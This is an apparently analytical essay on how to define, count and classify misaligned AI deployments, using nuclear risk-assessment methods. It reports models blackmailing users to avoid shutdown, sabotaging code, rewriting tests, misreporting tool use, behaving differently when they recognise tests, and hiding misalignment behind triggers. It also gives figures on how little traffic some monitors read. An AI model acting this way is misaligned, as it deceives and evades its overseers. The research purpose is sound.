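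Developers also write these documents themselves, so a developer could lower its count by editing the text. A developer with a short, vague standard would have fewer breaches than one with a long, precise standard. Some of the wording is too general to check. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) sums up its aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

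### Coherent goals and hot messes

A much stricter definition counts a model as misaligned only if it pursues an unwanted goal consistently across different situations. Most stories about AI takeover involve this kind of misalignment, and a model that had it would probably be far more dangerous than one that occasionally breaks a rule. But models may also fail in ways this definition doesn't cover.

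Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are all scatter.

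If error is measured by squared distance on a question with four options, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that is right half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the three wrong options has an error-incoherence of about 0.67. The main results use a different measure of distance, but squared distance gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. When the researchers split the attempts at each task into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't just an effect of harder questions taking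 longer.

Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent errors on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

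Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of the wrong goal. If so, a definition based on coherent goals would miss most failures. That might be acceptable if only a sustained effort could cause a catastrophe, since random errors are unlikely to add up to a plan that takes months, but it would be a serious gap if one bad command to a power grid or a weapons system could cause one.

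The evidence is limited. All these models are well behind the current frontier, and the main tasks had known correct answers, because bias is defined only relative to a target. The researchers also believe that the training objectives for their tasks were close to what people wanted. Training that rewards the wrong thing is one of the main ways people expect misalignment to arise, and the researchers worry that in such cases consistent bias would come to dominate as models improve.

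Incoherent behaviour doesn't rule out misalignment either. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. But few people would call it an honest mistake if a model sabotaged its user's work in one run out of 20, even if it had no stable reason for doing so.

### Anthropic's definition of August 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was then available to a small group of customers. It considered actions that went against Claude's constitution or were otherwise self-evidently undesirable. The assessment included harmful side effects of such actions as well as intended harm, but excluded "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people.

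The company went into more detail in its next risk report, which came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes its definition, which makes misalignment a "latent property" of one particular computation that a model carries out "in a given context". Two conditions must hold for a computation to count as misaligned:

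- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution.
- It influences the model's output, or could plausibly do so.

"Latent" means that the misalignment need not be visible. A model could scheme within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one small piece of text, and still give a harmless-looking answer. That would count, because the scheming influenced the answer. The influence condition excludes objectionable material that a model processes without it affecting the model's behavior.

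"In a given context" means the same model can be misaligned in one conversation and aligned in the next. The reasonable person resembles the one courts use to judge negligence, but has much better evidence and may use tools not yet invented to read a model's internal workings. The definition sets out what would make a judgement correct, but real assessors lack those tools and may be unable to reach that judgement.

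The definitions disagree even about simple cases:

| What the model does | Not trying to do what people want | Breaches a published standard | Pursues a coherent unwanted goal | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a request and deletes the wrong files | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Rewrites a test so that faulty code passes | Yes | Yes | Not on this evidence | Yes |
| Plans sabotage, with no trace in its answer | Yes | Not if the standard covers only behaviour | Only if the aim persists | Yes, if the plan could affect the answer |
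| Breaks a minor law to save a user's life | No | Depends on the text | No | Yes, read literally |
| Secretly weakens safety research for months to gain power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Honest mistakes are hard to distinguish from misalignment in practice. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office quotes the company's account of an incident in which its model Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. The model then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", which was wrong. One assessor could call this a factual error, while another could say that a reasonable person would object to how the model talked itself out of the correct conclusion.

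### Adding up computations

A widely used model performs billions of computations, so if misalignment is a property of computations, we need a further rule for when to call the model itself misaligned. The simplest rule is to call a model misaligned if any of its computations is, but the result then depends mostly on how much the model is used. Suppose a model performs ten billion computations, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being misaligned. It would have ten misaligned computations on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. An identical model used a thousandth as much would have only about a 1% chance of counting as misaligned.

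Another option is to set a minimum share of computations that must be misaligned before a model counts as misaligned, but someone would have to choose that minimum. The share also depends on what counts as one computation. If a model does 1,000 tasks of 10,000 forward passes each, and one forward pass is misaligned, the share is one in 1,000 by task but one in ten million by forward pass. The definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't specify which unit to use.

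Anthropic's report equates risk with the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after allowing for safeguards. Mowshowitz calls this an "accounting identity" and accepts it as true, but he doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum or use it. The sum also measures harm rather than the number of misaligned models. Converting it into a count would require estimating the harm from each computation, which a surrogate is meant to avoid.

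Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem, because a reactor core contains thousands of fuel rods at different temperatures. They can use the peak temperature because a core that has lost its water heats up over a large area, so they can infer a lot about the rest of the core from its hottest point. But the worst of a model's ten billion computations may reveal almost nothing about the others.

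### Definitions that count every model or none

A strict rule would count every current frontier model as misaligned. Zhang and colleagues studied twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found clear cases of misalignment in all of them by looking at answers that differed sharply from those of the other models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall earlier experiments in which models from across the industry misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. They also report four newer kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

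The scenarios were artificial, and researchers chose many of them because they expected the models to misbehave. But a rule that counts any misaligned behaviour would still count these models as misaligned. Even Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best-aligned release so far, was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. With 20 releases a year, *F* would be 20. It would stay at 20 even if developers made their models ten times safer but not perfect, so only *P* would provide useful information.

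If a model must have a dangerous coherent goal to count as misaligned, the count for Anthropic's models would be zero, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had such a goal, and it said the same of its earlier models in a heading of its February *Risk Report* (2026).

It is also hard to learn much from a count of zero. If none of 20 releases is misaligned, the true frequency could still be as high as about 14% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a coherent hidden goal might also behave well to avoid getting caught. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle do this for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because less skilful attempts should have been discovered first. That argument gets weaker as models get better at hiding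 things.

A definition between these extremes could count only misbehaviour that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's report has a similar category, which Mowshowitz paraphrases as severe misalignment. Rewriting a test that checks the safety of the next AI model might qualify, but rewriting one in a student's homework would not. This definition would exclude many trivial cases and should correlate better with later harm, though assessors would have to agree on which misbehaviour qualifies.

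### Objections to leaving out mistakes

Mowshowitz likes Anthropic's definition "a lot" but would change it in two ways. He would replace "constitution" with any document that sets out a system's intended properties, so that the definition could apply to other companies. An industry-wide count would need that change. He would also require the reasonable person to find the computation unacceptable and unjustified after reflection, since breaking a law can be right and sometimes every available option violates some rule. The second change would fix the case in the table where a model breaks a minor law to save a life, but it would give assessors one more thing to disagree about.

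He also thinks the report concentrates too much on intentional harm. He points to failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says most of the harm he saw in that case was incidental. This objection applies better to the report's scenarios than to its definitions, because by his own paraphrase, harm-inducing misalignment includes harm that the model did not intend. The definitions do leave out harm from sloppy work or missing information.

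Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to that exclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Soares argues that an AI can bring about a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. It might carelessly start a group of subordinate agents or train a new model, and the agents or model might then pursue aims nobody wanted. Mowshowitz thinks the definition treats the carelessness as a failure of capability or execution, and what follows as the misalignment.

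That answer works for counting deployments in some cases. If a careless model helps train a misaligned successor, the successor adds one to the count when a company deploys it. Subordinate agents are harder to count. They may start work within seconds, with no release that anyone would record, and do damage before anyone assesses them. Whoever keeps the count would have to treat them as part of the original deployment or leave them out. Leaving them out would be a growing problem, since developers increasingly use AI to build and run other AI.

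Counting every careless act as misalignment would catch these cases, but it would also count a chatbot that gets a date wrong. Recording dangerous carelessness separately seems better. An analyst could then add its frequency to that of misalignment, much as analysts add up different kinds of accident in a PRA, and still see whether training for better motives or for greater competence would reduce the total more.

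### Whose intentions count?

All these definitions need someone whose wishes or rules set the standard. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment has no meaning until we say for whom. Borrowing from economics, he treats an AI system as an agent working for principals, who may include its developers, its users and the people it affects. Misalignment can then come from badly specified objectives, information the principals lack, or conflicts between the principals.

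A predictive policing system, for example, may learn from biased arrest records. The police might be satisfied with it, while the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that.

Nearly every system is misaligned with somebody's interests, so a count that considered everyone affected would include nearly every model. On LaCroix's approach, misalignment also depends partly on the relations between people and a system, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. Researchers can still use one named standard without claiming that it is the only legitimate one. But if that standard considers only the developer's wishes, a model that faithfully helps its developer seize power is classed as aligned, and the risk it poses has to be calculated separately.

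A short named standard could count a release as misaligned if, in its intended uses, the model would deceive the people responsible for overseeing it, sabotage their work, evade their controls or take access they had refused. A fixed panel would decide by majority vote whether an apparent case was an honest mistake. Assessors should find it easier to agree about these acts than about a model's goals, and most routes to an AI takeover would involve at least one of them. However, nobody has measured how well assessors would agree on this list, and the standard would miss a model whose misalignment never showed in its behaviour. It would also count almost every frontier model as misaligned if a single lapse in a contrived test were enough, so it needs to specify a minimum rate and the conditions for measuring it.

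## How often must a model misbehave before it counts?

A model can respond differently to the same request. It might sabotage its user's work in one conversation out of ten million and behave well in all the others. That model must count as either misaligned or aligned under a yes-or-no definition.

### Rare behaviour at high volume

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that it behaves well *N* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that it misbehaves at least once is

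1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For *p* = 10⁻⁷, the chance rises with use as follows:

| Uses | Expected events | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁷ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁸ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁹ | 100 | Practically 100% |

People send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At that volume almost any model has misbehaved at least once, so counting every model that has ever misbehaved would mostly pick out the popular ones.

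Angell and colleagues also show how much a single try can miss. They took 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details, and sent each one 10,000 times to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 tries, it had done so at least once for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These requests test whether a model refuses to help with harm, which is not quite the same as testing for misalignment, but a single try would miss rare sabotage or deception just as easily.

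The probability also varies greatly between requests that mean the same thing. Phi-4, another of the five, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. The *p* in the formula is therefore an average over the requests people make.

### What clean tests can exclude

If a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no misbehaviour, *p* could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

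(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100,000 clean tests, *p* could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which would mean 30,000 events in a billion uses, though the true number might also be zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a clean result cannot distinguish between probabilities far below 1/*n*, such as 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. To show with this confidence that a model will misbehave less than once on average over its service life, a developer would need about three times as many tests as the model will have uses.

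The bound is weaker if the tests are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested models with 30 questions, each in six wordings, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units because answers to different wordings of the same question are correlated. If all 180 answers were clean, counting each answer separately would give a bound of 3/180, or 1.7%, while counting only the questions would give a more cautious bound of 3/30, or 10%.

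The tests also have to resemble real use. Most safety tests don't, because developers pick difficult or hostile prompts to provoke failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried a more representative method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

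The researchers' predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The predictions are useful, but overall they were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the predicted rate but exceeded the limit after release.

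Simulating real conversations doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* bound can fail completely if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A model that recognised every test could pass any number of them and still misbehave outside them. Recognising tests seems to be easy. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

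In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not tell how much of this improvement came from better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

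Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed its targets were real.

Evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguish test prompts from real ones internally, but a model could do so without acting on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had little effect on open models' answers. It also warns that counting how often models mention a test may be unreliable, since a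 model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Kaplan found no sign that results differed for questions that looked more like tests, but he studied two small models and could not rule out a difference.

He fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so tests with reasoning on may be a poor guide to how their customers' version behaves.

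A model could also deliberately keep its misbehavior rare. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some frontier models can take an action at close to a specified low rate when instructed to.

### Frequent misbehaviour in rare situations

A model can also have a low average rate of misbehaviour yet misbehave often in a narrow set of situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models its team had fine-tuned. Members of the same group had earlier found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. Other researchers suppressed the effect by mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning data, training on harmless data afterwards, or adding an instruction during training that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. The paper tested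 whether these remedies remove the misalignment or only hide it.

The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, collected 100 answers to each, and had AI judges label them. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the harmful training data.

| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
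| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |
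| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The cue brought out misalignment on subjects unrelated to the code training, including harmful advice and extreme views. The last row is more encouraging, because enough harmless training afterwards nearly eliminated the misalignment, even with the cue.

People who don't know which training data were harmful are unlikely to guess the cues. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that could make it adopt Hitler's persona, and tried to prevent this by instructing it during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without any such instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona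 back.

These were small fine-tuning runs on deliberately harmful data, and the researchers judged written answers rather than actions. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic Anthropic experiment with a similar result, though. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the model's misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

This kind of misalignment makes it hard to give a model a single rate of misbehavior. A hypothetical model might misbehave in 20% of conversations that contain a certain cue and in no others. If the cue appears in one of every 100,000 conversations with a general chatbot, the overall rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A test on 100,000 typical conversations would have an 82% chance of finding no misbehavior, but a billion conversations would produce about 2,000 cases. In a coding tool where half of all conversations contain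 the cue, the same model would misbehave 10% of the time.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Nuclear analysts estimate the failure rate of emergency cooling from the failure rates of its parts. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed a similar method for AI. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Researchers would look inside the model for patterns that lead to such a suggestion, instead of searching for a project description that produces one. If a catastrophic suggestion required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimated probability would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

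This approach is appealing because it might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Even a very careful pretender should have a small chance of slipping up, and that chance should be higher than a well-meaning model's chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. However, the multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If one unusual request could activate all 20, the estimate would be far too low, just as a fault tree underestimates risk if it ignores a flood that disables both pumps. The methods had also not yet outperformed importance sampling, an older technique.

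In 2026, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an event. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models.

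Another technique estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Researchers might find the worst 10% of responses, search similar responses for the worst 10% of those, and so on. Four stages would reach a probability of 10⁻⁴ without waiting for a one-in-10,000 event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses stages to estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

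*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied stages to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no access to their internals and as few as 200 queries. It measured excessively long or repetitive answers, which come in degrees. Sabotage may be harder to approach in stages, because there may be no series of slightly worse answers leading up to it. The reported probabilities also apply to artificial prompts generated by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

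Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate each test query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries. *Q*(*n*) is the level of this chance that only one query in *n* exceeds, and they found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to fall by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

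For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *Q* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold step in rarity, one query in 10,000 should have at least a 0.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 2% chance.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. They also forecast fairly accurately when Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. But they tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times beyond their data, and they assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution. If real users supply a cue that was absent from the tests, the forecasts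 may miss the misbehavior it triggers.

### Four rules for counting

These limits matter for the choice of counting rule. Four invented requirements for counting a model as misaligned are:

- **Any occurrence:** it misbehaves at least once in use.
- **Rate threshold:** it misbehaves in more than one use in 100,000.
- **Expected events:** it should misbehave at least ten times over its planned uses.
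- **Plausible trigger:** some condition that could arise in normal use makes it misbehave more than 1% of the time.

Three hypothetical models show how much the rules' results differ. The chatbot and the research agent each misbehave at a constant rate across all conditions. The coding tool misbehaves 20% of the time when a cue appears, and the cue appears once in ten million uses.

| Model | Rate per use | Planned uses | Any occurrence | Rate threshold | Expected events | Plausible trigger |
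|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | Almost certainly counts | No | Yes (100) | No |
| Research agent | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 63% chance | Yes | No (1) | No |
| Coding tool | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 86% chance | No | No (2) | Yes |

Counting any occurrence of misbehaviour is simple, but it would include nearly every popular model, and the research agent's status would depend on chance. Nobody could apply the rule on the day of deployment, before any misbehaviour has happened, and a developer that monitored its model closely would report more cases than one that didn't look. The rule makes more sense for acts so serious that even one is unacceptable, like the doomsday device in the Alignment Research Center's example.

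A rate threshold classifies a model by its behavior rather than its popularity, and it is testable if it isn't too low. Showing that a model meets a threshold of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent tests with no misbehavior. But the rule treats a model used a thousand times like one used ten billion times, and averaging over all uses can hide misbehavior triggered by rare cues. It also gives the same classification to models with quite different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with over 99.9% accuracy still differed by up to a factor of 2.4 in their estimated failure rates. The rule also requires a decision about whether a use is one message or an agent's whole day of work.

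Defining misalignment by the expected number of events accounts for the volume of use, but the same model could then count as aligned at a small company and misaligned at a large one. A company could also keep its model from counting as misaligned by planning for few uses and expanding later. Volume already affects *P*, the chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, so an analyst who includes it in the definition has to estimate *P* for models with many expected events. The expected number is also an average, which can hide how events cluster. Two expected events might mean two isolated lapses or, much more worryingly, a one-in-a-million chance that a widely shared document sets off two million copies at once.

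A rule based on plausible triggers would catch the coding tool, and it comes closest to the danger that Dubiński and colleagues describe. Its weakness is the word "plausible", which has to exclude inputs designed to cause misbehavior, because with enough effort people can find text that makes almost any model misbehave. Testing also can't show that no trigger exists, so the count would partly depend on how hard people searched, and a developer that searched less would look better.

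Combining a rate threshold with a list of conditions seems more workable. Before testing, assessors could list perhaps 50 conditions drawn from the model's intended uses, such as long agent tasks, coding formats and reasoning switched off. The model would count as misaligned if it misbehaved more than once in 1,000 uses under any one of them.

If a model passed 3,000 tests per condition without a failure, assessors could rule out a rate above the limit with 95% confidence. But allowing no failures would reject good models. A model with a misbehavior rate of one in 10,000 under every condition would fail 15 of the 150,000 tests on average. Assessors could instead run 10,000 tests per condition and allow up to four failures. A model exactly at the limit would then pass each condition only about 3% of the time, while a model with a tenth of that rate would pass more than 99% of the time.

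Running the 500,000 tests this requires should be feasible, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The model might still recognise the tests or have a trigger that nobody listed. Assessors can allow for both possibilities by stating a probability that the model exceeds the limit, even after a clean result. *F* requires only that probability.

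## How could misaligned deployments be sorted by type and severity?

A coding assistant that fakes test results too often adds one to *F*, the yearly number of misaligned deployments. A research agent that secretly weakens safety experiments also adds one, though it seems much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe. *P*, the average chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, therefore depends on the proportion of each kind. Nuclear analysts sort core damage accidents into groups because those accidents also differ greatly in how much harm they do.

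### Plant damage states and release categories

A Level 1 PRA can produce thousands of different paths to core damage. Simulating the aftermath of each one would take far too long, so analysts sort the paths into plant damage states by the plant's condition when the damage begins. They ask whether the cooling circuit is still at high pressure, whether there is electrical power, whether the water sprays in the containment building work, and whether coolant is leaking out past the containment. Paths with the same answers go into the same group, even if one began with an earthquake and another with a fire. Two burst pipes may end up in different groups if only one of them leaks outside the containment.

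Each plant damage state can lead to many releases, which analysts sort into release categories by how much radioactive material escapes and when. Releases in the same category should have similar consequences, so that one calculation can represent them all.

The NRC followed this rule closely in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of Surry and four other plants. Analysts roughly estimated how many early deaths and later cancers each release could cause, and grouped releases with similar estimates. They then subdivided the groups by when the release occurred relative to the evacuation.

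Grouping the possible accidents at Surry showed which ones posed most of the risk to the public, which the total core damage frequency alone could not show. Among accidents that started with faults inside the plant, loss of electrical power accounted for about two-thirds of the core damage frequency. Accidents in which coolant escaped past the containment accounted for less than a tenth, but they contributed most of the risk to the public because the containment could do little to hold back the radioactive material.

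The equivalent for AI would be a damage category, a group of misaligned deployments similar enough in type and severity to share one estimate of later harm. If *F*₁ is the yearly number of deployments in the first category and *P*₁ is their chance of leading to a catastrophe, then:

catastrophes per year through this route = *F*₁*P*₁ + *F*₂*P*₂ + …

### Anthropic's three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains the most detailed breakdown of misaligned deployments so far. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Most of the argument concerns unintended misalignment that could do harm through one of eight listed pathways. These include undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Separate claims cover deliberately engineered misalignment and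 pathways not on the list.

The report divides the main risk into three terms, using definitions that Mowshowitz paraphrases:

- **Known misalignment** is any form that the company has reason to think its models have.
- **Unknown severe pervasive misalignment** would appear over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- **Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment** would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

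Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. The breakdown can leave out unknown misalignment that isn't severe, because by definition it could not cause the harm in question.

Each term is then a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic rates the factors in words:

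| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, there are examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, after allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

The "very unlikely" rating in the second row rests on four arguments, each of which supports a weaker conclusion by itself. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each support rating severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained the current models each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

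Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they can fail only for separate reasons. These four mostly share the assumption that a misaligned model could not hide its misalignment from the people studying it, and the report acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if that assumption were wrong.

For context-dependent misalignment, the company makes similar arguments with less confidence. Mowshowitz thinks they are pretty weak and mostly amount to "our experience suggests this", though he still expects the conclusion to be true.

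He rejects the "somewhat likely" in the second row. If a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, then training and testing have already failed to reveal it, and the safeguards may well fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that such misalignment exists and that safeguards normally leave 30% of the harm unmitigated, which gives a product of 0.3%. If the flaw that escaped detection in testing also evades the monitors, 90% might be a better figure for the unmitigated share, and the product would triple to 0.9%. The formula allows for this only if analysts estimate the last factor on the assumption that the tests have already failed.

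### How much monitoring catches

The "likely" ratings for mitigation depend on Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to attempt something harmful many times before it caused a catastrophe, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and that the company would detect at least one and respond.

The strength of this argument depends on where the attempts happen. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one automated monitor reads 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If it picks its share at random and recognises every attempt it reads, it has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts at 25% coverage, but only a 3.9% chance at 0.2%. The monitor covers about half of the text from agent scaffolds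 at some point, and a second monitor covers some traffic in full, so the lower figure is not typical. But it matters for context-dependent misalignment, which by definition has fewer occasions to appear. At 0.2% coverage, this monitor would probably miss a flaw that produces 20 attempts, but would have about a 98% chance of catching one that produces 2,000.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

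In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk in this area "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The company thought its arguments still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

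Mowshowitz agrees with "low" for much the same reason. He also points out that the report rates one part of the total risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total can't be lower than that.

The two ratings are not directly comparable. The February assessment focused on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August assessment excludes such mistakes, yet its rating is higher. Neither rating is numerical, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or by a factor of ten.

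Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds by whether the company knows about it and how easily tests would find it, whereas nuclear analysts use plant damage states to group accidents that should have similar consequences. A model that sabotages safety research could therefore fall under any of Anthropic's three kinds, and it would move from "unknown" to "known" when somebody noticed, even if the model hadn't changed.

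This way of sorting makes some sense because people can guard against a flaw they know about, which should lower the unmitigated share. It suits a company deciding where to look next, but for estimating *P* it groups very different dangers together.

### When the narrow context is real use

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to separating pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. He suspects that context-dependent misalignment is not much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and may be more dangerous. The narrow context might be "you are confident you are not in training and not in an eval", or it might be a situation where the model has a lot to gain.

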